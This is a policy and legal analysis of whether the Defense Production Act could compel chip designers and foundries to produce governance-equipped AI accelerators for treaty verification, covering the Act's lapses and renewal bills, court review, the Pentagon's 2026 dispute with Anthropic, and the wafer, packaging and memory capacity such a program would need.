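Congress ended the Defense Production Act's 2025 lapse in November by extending it to January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A third extension came in a stopgap spending law. An August draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiration date as December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to the White House announcement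 *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

One obvious place for a fourth extension is the next annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Congress had not enacted as of early December. Congress has renewed parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse would be unusual, but the powers did lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

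A lapse would not cancel orders that already have ratings, because section 717(c) of the Act allows contracts made under the authority before it expires to be carried out. Section 707, which protects suppliers from damages for delaying other customers' orders to comply with the Act, has no expiry date. The criminal penalties in section 103 would lapse, and the government could then sue or prosecute only over rights, liabilities and offenses that arose before the expiry date.

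Suppose a chip factory accepted a rated order in November, then moved it behind a commercial order in January while the Defense Production Act had lapsed. If it delivered the rated order late, it could still be in breach of contract. It is much less clear whether the government could make the factory restore the order's priority. Officials would argue that their right to priority arose in November, and the factory would answer that it complied with the law while the law was in force.

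Orders to suppliers raise a similar problem. A chip designer with a rated contract might need memory during the lapse and argue that passing on the rating is part of carrying out the old contract. The memory maker could answer that this is a new order and that nobody has the power to rate it. A program that had placed its wafer, packaging and memory orders before the expiry date would avoid this dispute unless it needed to order more during the lapse.

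Companies could still cooperate voluntarily during a lapse, because section 708 is permanent. It lets competitors coordinate under government supervision, with a defense against antitrust claims, if the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Trump made such a finding in a June 2026 memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Chip companies could use a section 708 agreement to settle on a common security design or to share packaging capacity. The attorney general would first have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and the agreement would last five years unless renewed.

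### How H.R. 7688 would change the powers

The main proposal for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In June, its sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding the same text to the defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). As of August, the Senate had no companion bill. If H.R. 7688 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

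The Congressional Research Service interprets the bill as limiting Title I to national emergencies declared by the President, natural disasters declared under the Stafford Act, and public health emergencies. If that is right, an agency could rate an order for governance-equipped accelerators only while one of these was in effect.

But the bill puts the new condition in section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings. As worded, the condition would apply only when the President controlled general civilian distribution, so ordinary ratings would remain available without an emergency. The bill would change the rating power itself only slightly, by requiring the President to deem a contract "necessary" to promote the national defense, where "necessary or appropriate" is enough today.

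Where the emergency condition applied, an existing declaration could satisfy it, because the bill does not require a new one. But the President would have to use the powers "to address" that emergency, and many current declarations support sanctions on particular countries and have nothing to do with chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14105 is a closer match. It declared an emergency in August 2023 over advances in semiconductors, AI and other sensitive technologies by countries of concern, and named China as one. If that emergency was still in force, limits on memory for ordinary accelerators could plausibly address it, provided they supported an agreement that restrained China.

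For an agreement about the dangers of AI systems themselves, regardless of who builds them, the President would be legally safer making a new declaration. That takes little more than a signature, so the condition would only modestly restrain a President who wanted to act.

The bill's time limit would be a greater obstacle. Controls on civilian distribution could last one year, plus up to 180 more days after a report to Congress, or about 18 months in all. Published estimates for developing and deploying new governance-equipped chips start at two years. Controls imposed at the start of a program would expire before the factories had many chips to make, so the President would do better to wait until the design was finished before imposing them.

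Other parts of the bill would make a chip program easier. Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". This category comes from the rules on foreign investment and includes items under certain export controls, so it probably covers advanced AI chips. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying a rating tenfold, to $100,000, which is still a trivial amount for a large chip company.

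### How broadly to read the Act

Supporters of a broad reading can cite the broad list in section 702 and the discretion section 101(a) gives the President to decide what is necessary or appropriate. They can also cite the Act's opening policy findings, in which Congress recognized a need for capacity to meet "unique technological requirements" and for diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when defense needs can't be met in time. Verifiable chips for a new kind of treaty fit that language well. Administrations of both parties have used the Act for nonmilitary purposes, including vaccines and clean energy, and Congress has since renewed it without narrowing the definition.

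In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a wartime law has become a general tool of presidential economic intervention "under an ever-expanding definition of national defense". A program to verify AI treaties would be a good example of the expansion he criticizes. Some members of Congress objected on similar grounds when the Biden administration used the Act for clean energy.

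The clean energy precedent is also weaker than it looks because the administration relied on Title III, under which the government offers companies money they can refuse. Companies normally have to accept rated orders, and the customers whose orders are delayed as a result have no say. A judge might accept a loose connection to defense for a subsidy but require a closer one before letting the government disrupt other people's contracts.

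Critics can also point to pending amendments to the definition of national defense. H.R. 7688 would add public health emergency preparedness, and S. 3600 would add housing. These additions would be unnecessary if the definition already covered anything important to the country. The argument is not conclusive, because sponsors sometimes amend a law only to remove doubt, but it suggests that Congress sees the definition as limited.

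The broad reading seems strong enough to cover chips that the government buys for a defense program to monitor a rival. It is much weaker support for a general requirement that American companies install verifiable chips, especially if that requirement can be justified only as critical infrastructure protection.

### What a court could review

The government would have the most freedom in deciding that a particular contract needed priority, because section 101(a) leaves that judgment to the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute commits to the President's discretion. A finding that memory chips were scarce would probably get similar deference, at least if some evidence supported it. A President who rationed memory without such a finding would be in a much weaker legal position.

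Whether treaty verification falls within the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense is a question of statutory interpretation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must answer such questions themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. A challenger would therefore do best to attack the program's legal basis rather than the President's assessment of the danger.

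A written approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security would be easier to challenge in court than a presidential finding, so officials with a doubtful case would want the President's signature. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements, but not from that law's chapter on judicial review. That chapter applies only to agencies, and the Supreme Court has held that the President is not one.

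The supplier would have little reason to sue, because section 707 protects it from damages if it complies, even if a court later rules the order invalid. Customers whose orders were displaced would have more reason, but they could not recover their losses from the supplier and would need a court to stop the rated order before the factory finished the wafers.

A supplier could refuse the order, wait for the government to seek an injunction under section 706, and then argue that the program falls outside the Act. It would risk prosecution if it lost. H.R. 7688 would send all civil challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. This would remove a stage of litigation and might produce a ruling while the chips were still in production.

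## Can a rating make a company build a chip it does not yet sell?

A company that receives a rated order for governance-equipped accelerators can respond that it doesn't sell such a chip, so it may not need to argue about the meaning of national defense. The regulation normally allows a company to refuse an order for that reason, but lawyers disagree about whether the government could overrule the refusal. This argument is much stronger for a chip designer such as Nvidia than for a foundry, a factory that makes whatever design its customer submits.

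### When a supplier may refuse

A supplier may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" under section 700.13 of the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full. It may also refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, a private buyer that makes the same item itself, or an order that would break another Commerce rule issued under the Act.

A company may also refuse to sell an item that it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in two years. This could protect a cloud company that designs accelerators for its own data centers, even if those accelerators had excellent security features. Once the company has sold some, it loses part of that protection. If it had sold 20,000 of these chips in the past two years, for instance, it would have to accept rated orders for at least that many.

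A supplier may use these grounds only if it doesn't discriminate among customers. If Nvidia built special versions of a chip for large cloud companies, it would have trouble telling the Pentagon that it never does custom work. The grounds also apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce could tell Nvidia to accept an order for a chip it has never made. Nvidia would then have no defense under the regulation and would have to rely on the Act itself.

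### Priority and compelled production

Both sides could quote section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act. It lets the President require "any person he finds to be capable" of performing a contract to accept it, and Nvidia is surely capable of designing an accelerator with a meter on it. But Congress granted this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority over other contracts. Nvidia could argue that a chip nobody has designed isn't waiting behind other orders, so there is no priority to assure. The government would answer that Nvidia's engineers and test laboratories have other work waiting, and that work on the new chip can be given priority over it.

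Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes queue-jumping from compelled contracting. Agencies regularly jump the queue for products that a company already sells. Compelled contracting, which makes a company take on new work, is largely untested. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that they can force companies to accept contracts for products those companies don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees, arguing that if Congress had intended this, it should have said so clearly.

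The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports Baker's reading. The doctrine makes courts skeptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous text. The justices recently used it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. It may apply less strongly here because the Act openly authorizes some compulsion. But, as Rozenshtein notes, a demand becomes harder to defend the further it departs from priority access to existing products.

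During the pandemic in 2020, the government used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors, which had never sold them. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator company, so the case did not settle whether a rating can make a company build a product it does not yet sell.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing compelled production in February 2026, in a dispute about software. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Officials threatened that if Anthropic did not accept their terms by that Friday, they would use the Defense Production Act to obtain the software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg's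 *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Rozenshtein, a law professor writing the next day, thought the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. If it wanted Claude without the contractual limits, officials could say they were asking for the same model on new terms and rely on the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service it sold. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favored the government.

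If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the retrained model would look much more like a new product. The government could still point out that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology.

Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". Lawfare reports that by the Friday deadline, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label rests on a different statute, so the later lawsuits over it don't show what the Defense Production Act can compel.

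Making a new chip is more like retraining a model than changing contract terms, because engineers have to alter the product. Rozenshtein's closest analogy for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' powers. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Nvidia than it had against Apple.

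Some of Anthropic's arguments would also be weaker coming from a chip company. Anthropic could claim that training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment, a question courts have not settled. A chip company would have a harder time claiming that a circuit expresses an opinion by counting operations. Dodge also observed that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Nvidia could hardly call a simple location check unsafe, though it might say so of a licensing feature that hackers could use to shut chips down.

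A chip company would have more time in court, though. Bullock expected the criminal penalties to make Anthropic comply under protest and immediately ask for a restraining order. Nvidia could do the same, and since designing a chip takes a year or more, judges could rule well before tape-out. Officials might prefer to avoid a court fight, and Baker notes that a company will sometimes cooperate because it knows the power exists, even if no one invokes it.

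### Designers and foundries

A foundry sells wafer processing, and each customer brings its own design. A governance-equipped accelerator is no more unusual to a foundry than any other new chip, so the foundry could rarely claim that it doesn't supply the item. The US foundry SkyWater Technology already has guidance on rated orders, *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), in which it warns that the government may seek an injunction making a supplier stop all other work until it has completed its rated orders. Such an injunction would hurt a busy foundry far more than a $10,000 fine.

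A foundry could still refuse a design that needed something it didn't offer. A chip that meters its own use, for example, has to keep its count when the power is off. If the design called for a kind of permanent memory that the foundry couldn't make on its most advanced process, the order would be for an item the foundry doesn't supply. A packaging company could refuse to make a tamper-proof enclosure on the same ground. Designers could avoid most of these refusals by using only what the factories already offer, though this might make the chips less secure.

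A foundry can't make a modified Nvidia chip without Nvidia's design files, which Nvidia doesn't sell. The designer could therefore block a program much more easily than the foundry could. If Nvidia refused, the government could look for another designer and have the same foundry make that company's chip. Broadcom, for example, designs custom accelerators for customers such as Google, so it would struggle to reject a rated order for chip design as "a service not performed". Nvidia could make that claim more convincingly because it mainly sells chips of its own design.

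### Three possible orders

How easily a designer could refuse depends on how much the new chip differs from one it already sells. The regulation doesn't say how large a difference makes a new item. The nearest guide is the rule that amending an order to make "a minor variation in size or design" before production starts doesn't create a new order.

The government's case is strongest when an accelerator already contains a protected key, a secure processor and suitable counters, and needs only new firmware (the built-in software that controls it). The designer can't deny that it sells the chip, and officials could describe the firmware as a minor variation. They would still need the company's help, because modern accelerators accept only firmware that their maker has signed.

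Advocates and industry disagree about how much firmware can do on today's chips, even for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports mandatory location verification, says verification needs no hardware changes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois says Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

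Before ordering anything, Commerce could use the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Act to ask chip designers what security hardware their products already contain, including features they have never switched on. The Biden administration used that power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

A rating would speed delivery of new chips with the firmware, but it would do little for the firmware itself, because firmware doesn't need a place in a factory's production queue. A rated purchase of new chips also would not oblige owners of existing chips to install the firmware.

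If Nvidia had to add metering blocks to an accelerator it already sells, officials might again call the change a minor variation, because the blocks need very few transistors in the design that Ansari describes. Nvidia would answer that even a small change in transistor count requires a new layout, new masks and months of testing. Nvidia seems to have the better argument, but only slightly if it was already planning a revision for its commercial customers.

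An agency probably couldn't get around this by placing a rated order for the current chip and then amending it. So large a change would probably count as a new order, and Nvidia could reject it on the ground that it doesn't supply the revised chip.

If Commerce overrode that refusal, Nvidia would still normally get to name the earliest delivery date it could meet. For a chip that exists only as a specification, that date depends largely on its engineers' judgment. A reluctant company could choose a very cautious date without saying anything false, and few officials would know enough to challenge it.

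Nvidia plainly doesn't supply a chip with a new architecture and new security throughout. Commerce would have to direct the company to accept the order, and the government would need a court to adopt the broad reading that Baker rejects.

Even if the government won in court, it and the company would still have to agree on a price, a specification and who owned the design, which is most of what they would do in a voluntary contract. The rule that ties the price to that of a comparable unrated order would not help, because there would be no comparable order, and section 104 of the Act rules out price controls unless Congress has authorized them. Security would also be a problem, because inspectors would be relying on a design team that never wanted the job to find the flaws in its own work.

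| Order | Can the designer refuse? | Can the foundry refuse? | What would a rating add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chip with new firmware | Probably not, though it could dispute the firmware work | No, the wafers are the same | Faster delivery of new chips |
| Revised version of a current chip | Probably, unless Commerce directs otherwise | Only if the design needs a process it doesn't offer | Priority for prototypes and production once a design exists |
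| New architecture | Yes, unless Commerce directs otherwise and the courts agree | Only if the design needs a process it doesn't offer | The same, but much later |

Commerce might also pressure chip designers without ordering anyone to design a chip. Officials could use the allocation power to reserve a growing share of high-bandwidth memory for chips with governance features. Memory makers would have to comply, because the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to accept every allocation order, with limited exceptions. Nvidia could then either add the features or sell fewer chips. The plan would probably require presidential findings, and it would waste memory if the reservation took effect before any designer was ready.

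### Paying for a design

The simplest way to get a new chip is to pay a willing company to develop it. An ordinary development contract can cover the engineering, give the government rights to the design and let inspectors examine it during development. It also removes the company's main ground for refusal, since the company has agreed to supply the chip. The agency can then rate the contract, which gives the designer priority for prototype wafers, packaging and outside testing.

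Once the company has voluntarily sold the finished chip, it would find it difficult to refuse later rated orders by saying it doesn't supply that chip. A cautious company might therefore ask for a limit on future orders before signing the first contract.

Title III of the Act offers other ways to pay. Under section 301, the government can guarantee private loans to companies that supply critical technology. Outside a declared national emergency, the President must first determine, among other things, that the borrower can't get credit on reasonable terms without the guarantee. Nvidia can get such credit, so it wouldn't qualify, but a start-up designing secure processors might.

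Section 303 lets the President buy critical technology items, or commit to buying them, for government use or resale. For example, the government might promise to buy 500,000 governance-equipped accelerators at a fixed price if they passed a security inspection by a certain date. It could keep some and resell the rest to data-center companies. A designer would then know it had a customer before spending money on a chip that commercial buyers may not want.

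Title III can also pay for new production capacity, which a rating by itself doesn't create. Section 107 lets the President offer incentives to "develop, maintain, modernize, restore, and expand" domestic sources of critical components. It also lists developing substitutes for critical components as one way to secure supply, and a verifiable accelerator could count as a substitute for an ordinary one. However, the focus on domestic sources is awkward because so much advanced chip production is in Taiwan.

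### Requiring the features by law

Congress could instead require chip companies to add the features. The leading proposal, the anti-smuggling Chip Security Act, is in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the text came out on December 8 and that the House could vote on it that week. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 9. Last year, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure from the defense bill.

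The Chip Security Act might not produce a new chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gave Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Commerce would have to use techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect, so the requirement could not force a company to invent a new architecture.

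Under the committee's version, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, though it could decide not to. If the final law kept that schedule and passed this month, chips might not need the stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

The requirement would also leave out much of what a treaty needs. It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so accelerators that stay in American data centers would be exempt. It is meant to detect smuggling, which doesn't require metering or workload attestation. It could still help a later rating program. If Commerce chose location checks in firmware, Nvidia would already be selling chips with them, so it could not refuse a rated order for such chips on the ground that it doesn't supply them. The committee's version would also let Commerce keep a record of where every exported advanced chip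 is and who uses it, which Rehman thinks could help verify a treaty.

A law written for a treaty could go much further and require metering or attestation in every new accelerator from a set date. Designers would have to build in these features even if the government bought no chips, and Baker's objection would no longer apply because Congress would have stated the obligation clearly. But such a law would also make ratings less important. If every new accelerator had the features, governance-equipped chips would no longer compete with ordinary ones for wafers, and a rating would mainly determine which customers got their chips first.

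## How much factory capacity would the chips need, and where is it?

A program to build one million governance-equipped accelerators would need roughly 45,000 leading-node wafers, 64,000 packaging wafers and 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory would be the hardest of the three to get. The leading-node wafers would be the easiest, and they are also the part that US factories can best supply. TSMC already makes AI processors in Arizona, but it packages them in Taiwan, and most of the memory comes from South Korea.

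These figures are for a hypothetical accelerator with two 800 mm² processor dies and eight memory stacks, which is close to Nvidia's B300. Feith gave the Senate an estimate of 6.89 million B300 equivalents for 2026 production, and one million of these accelerators would be about a seventh of that.

### Processor wafers

A leading-node wafer is 300 mm across. Dividing its area by the area of a die gives too high a count, because dies are rectangular and some at the edge are incomplete. A standard approximation subtracts those:

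dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer diameter and S is the die area. For an 800 mm² die, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves 64 whole dies.

Some of the dies on each wafer won't work. If 70% do, each wafer supplies about 45 good dies, and the two million dies in the order require about 44,600 wafers. Packaging failures destroy some good dies too. If 2% of packages fail, the total rises to about 45,600 wafers.

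The factory capacity needed depends heavily on yield. The research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the supply of AI chip components gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for advanced processes. The table leaves out packaging losses.

| Share of dies that work | Wafers with two 600 mm² dies (90 per wafer) | Wafers with two 800 mm² dies (64 per wafer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44,400 | 62,500 |
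| 70% | 31,700 | 44,600 |
| 85% | 26,100 | 36,800 |

A program that chose the newest process would probably start near the top row and move down as the factory gained experience.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because one defect ruins less of the wafer. If defects fall at random and 70% of 800 mm² dies work, about 84% of 400 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. An accelerator made of four 400 mm² dies would have the same total silicon, but one million such accelerators would need only about 33,400 wafers, a quarter fewer. However, inspectors of a treaty chip would have to check four dies and the links between them.

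The governance features would add hardly any wafers to the order. Ansari's metering blocks take up less than 1% of a chip's transistors, and a wafer still holds 64 dies if each die is 1% larger. Even a 5% increase in die area would add only about 2,200 wafers.

Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 576,000 wafers from its 5 nm family and 400,000 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The 5 nm family includes the process Nvidia uses for the B300. An order for 45,000 wafers is less than 5% of those shipments combined. TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, has less capacity. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts it at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and cites other estimates as high as 140,000. At those capacities, the order would take between a third and half of a month's production.

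### Packaging and memory

In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. The two dies cover 1,600 mm², and eight memory stacks measuring 11 mm by 11 mm cover another 968 mm². With gaps, the interposer needs to be about 2,800 mm². Interposers are also cut from 300 mm wafers, and roughly 16 of this size fit on each. More than 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packages now work, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026), so one million accelerators need about 64,000 packaging wafers. If the layout allowed only 14 interposers per wafer, they would need about 73,000.

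TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates it at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 from the research firm TrendForce. The order would use about half a month of this capacity.

The memory is harder to compare because Epoch AI measures the supply in dollars. It estimates that HBM makers sold $11.2 billion of memory in the last quarter of 2025. With 36 gigabytes in each stack, the notional accelerator has 288 gigabytes, the same as a B300. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, a range that Epoch AI applies to an older generation of memory, one million accelerators would need $3.5 billion to $4.3 billion of HBM, or about a month of world production at the late-2025 rate. Newer memory probably costs more per gigabyte, which would raise the share of production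 needed, but production has also grown since 2025.

| Component | Needed for one million accelerators | Estimated supply per month | Time if the order took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-node wafers | 45,000 | 325,000 (TSMC 3 nm and 5 nm, late 2025) | 4 days |
| Packaging wafers | 64,000 | 130,000 (TSMC CoWoS, end of 2026) | 15 days |
| HBM stacks | 8 million | 7–9 million (all makers, late 2025) | About a month |

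The capacity figures are for different dates, which makes packaging look more plentiful than it should. At the end of 2025, TSMC could package only about 70,000 wafers a month. At that rate, packaging the order would take 27 days, almost as long as making the memory.

Making 20 million accelerators, about as many as the world's current stock of frontier AI chips, would take all of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output for nearly three months, all of its packaging output for ten months and all of the world's memory output for around 20 months. A treaty might need fewer chips, because many in the current stock are older and slower.

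### The scarcest step

The bottleneck in AI chip production has already shifted once, from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and by the end of 2025 the four companies were using an estimated 84% of it, while their share of the world's HBM had risen to 97%. They used only about a tenth of advanced processor wafers in 2025, because phones and PCs need those too. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone bought more 3 nm wafers than the four companies combined.

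Memory still appears to be the scarcest component. In October 2026, SK Hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). The packaging shortage is milder. techsoda cites a TrendForce projection that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by year-end. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

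Processor wafers are also getting scarcer. By September, TSMC was short of both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Epoch AI expects this shortage to worsen as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm.

New governance-equipped chips might not be ready to manufacture until 2028 or later, and the scarcest inputs could be different by then. TSMC plans to double its CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI, but SK Hynix warns that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The safest assumption for a program starting now is that it will have to compete for memory.

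A program to make governance-equipped chips would compete for memory with buyers who have already signed contracts. Ganglani reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company's output is effectively sold out through 2029 if deals still under negotiation are included. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) describes similar conditions across the memory industry.

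Nvidia is the largest of these buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM and 59% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Its share of packaging may shrink in 2027 as AMD's grows, according to a Morgan Stanley forecast in Yang's *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026). Nvidia would still have far more memory and packaging on order than a new program could quickly arrange.

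The choice of designer therefore matters as much as the rating. If Nvidia accepted a rated order for one million governance-equipped accelerators, it could make fewer of its ordinary chips and use the memory and packaging it had already booked, so it might not need any memory allocated to other companies. A start-up with an excellent secure design would have no bookings, so suppliers would have to fill its rated order with memory allocated to other customers. However, Nvidia also has one of the best legal grounds for refusing to design the chip.

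A program could also design its chips to need less of the scarce memory. Using six memory stacks per accelerator instead of eight would save two million stacks across one million accelerators, though each accelerator would hold less of a large model. The designer could also accept slower memory. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth it required for its Vera Rubin chips by 13% so that more of the memory makers' output would qualify. A treaty chip doesn't have to be the fastest on the market, so its designer could perhaps lower the requirement further, as long as data centers would still want to use the chip.

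More packaging capacity would also help, but equipment for new lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). A priority rating doesn't automatically extend to production equipment.

### Why priority for wafers alone isn't enough

An accelerator needs all three components, so the scarcest one limits output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer has booked enough processor dies for 100,000 accelerators a month, enough packaging for 80,000 and enough memory for 50,000. It can finish 50,000 a month. Suppose also that a rating doubles the supply of any component it covers.

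| Components with priority | Dies for | Packaging for | Memory for | Finished per month | Time for one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 20 months |
| Wafers only | 200,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 20 months |
| Memory only | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 12.5 months |
| Memory and packaging | 100,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 months |
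| All three | 200,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 months |

Priority for wafers alone would not get the last chip finished any sooner. Commercial customers would lose wafers, and each month the designer would store enough extra dies for 150,000 accelerators it couldn't finish. Priority for memory would save seven and a half months, and packaging would then become the limit.

Wafers would matter more if the designer had plenty of memory, or if the chip used a process with scarce capacity, such as 2 nm. Officials would need to know the designer's bookings for each component before deciding which orders to rate. The Act's information-gathering powers could help them get this information, at least from companies in the United States.

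### Where the factories are

Analysts often credit TSMC with about 90% of the world's advanced processor capacity, most of it in Taiwan. Its main American site is in Phoenix, Arizona. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first factory there has made chips in volume on N4, a 4 nm-class process, since late 2024. TSMC aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips at the second factory in the second half of 2027. It aims to start volume production on N2 and A16, two more advanced processes, at the third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on the fifth factory on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date.

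TSMC's page on its Arizona site gives the planned output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Apple's orders give a rough idea of current output. GeekRadar reports that the first factory is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If those chips average 100 mm² and 85% of them work, they take about 15,000 wafers a month. The notional order would use as many wafers as Apple does in three months. If Apple's chips are smaller, Apple is using fewer wafers and the order would be a larger share of the factory's output.

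TSMC's first Arizona factory could make the dies for an accelerator like the B300. In July 2026, it produced some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300, but they had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026). A program that relied on Arizona today would get wafers made in the United States but would still have to wait for packaging in Taiwan.

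Two plants under construction in Arizona could change this. The packaging company Amkor is building one in Peoria and has moved its expected start of production from 2027 to 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Amkor and TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June to expand advanced packaging in the state, as Chen reported in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (2026). TSMC has also begun work on its own packaging plant, and a TSMC executive quoted in *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* said the goal was to have CoWoS there before 2029.

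U.S. production of memory is further behind. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes its most advanced memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan. It is building factories in Idaho and New York, but has postponed opening the first New York factory from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Step | Main location | In the United States now | Planned US plants |
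|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | Taiwan | TSMC, Arizona (4 nm); Intel, Arizona (18A) | TSMC, Arizona (3 nm in late 2027, 2 nm by the end of the decade); Intel, Ohio (2030) |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Intel, New Mexico (EMIB) | Amkor, Arizona (2028); TSMC, Arizona (before 2029) |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | None in volume | Micron's Idaho and New York factories could supply some of the memory |

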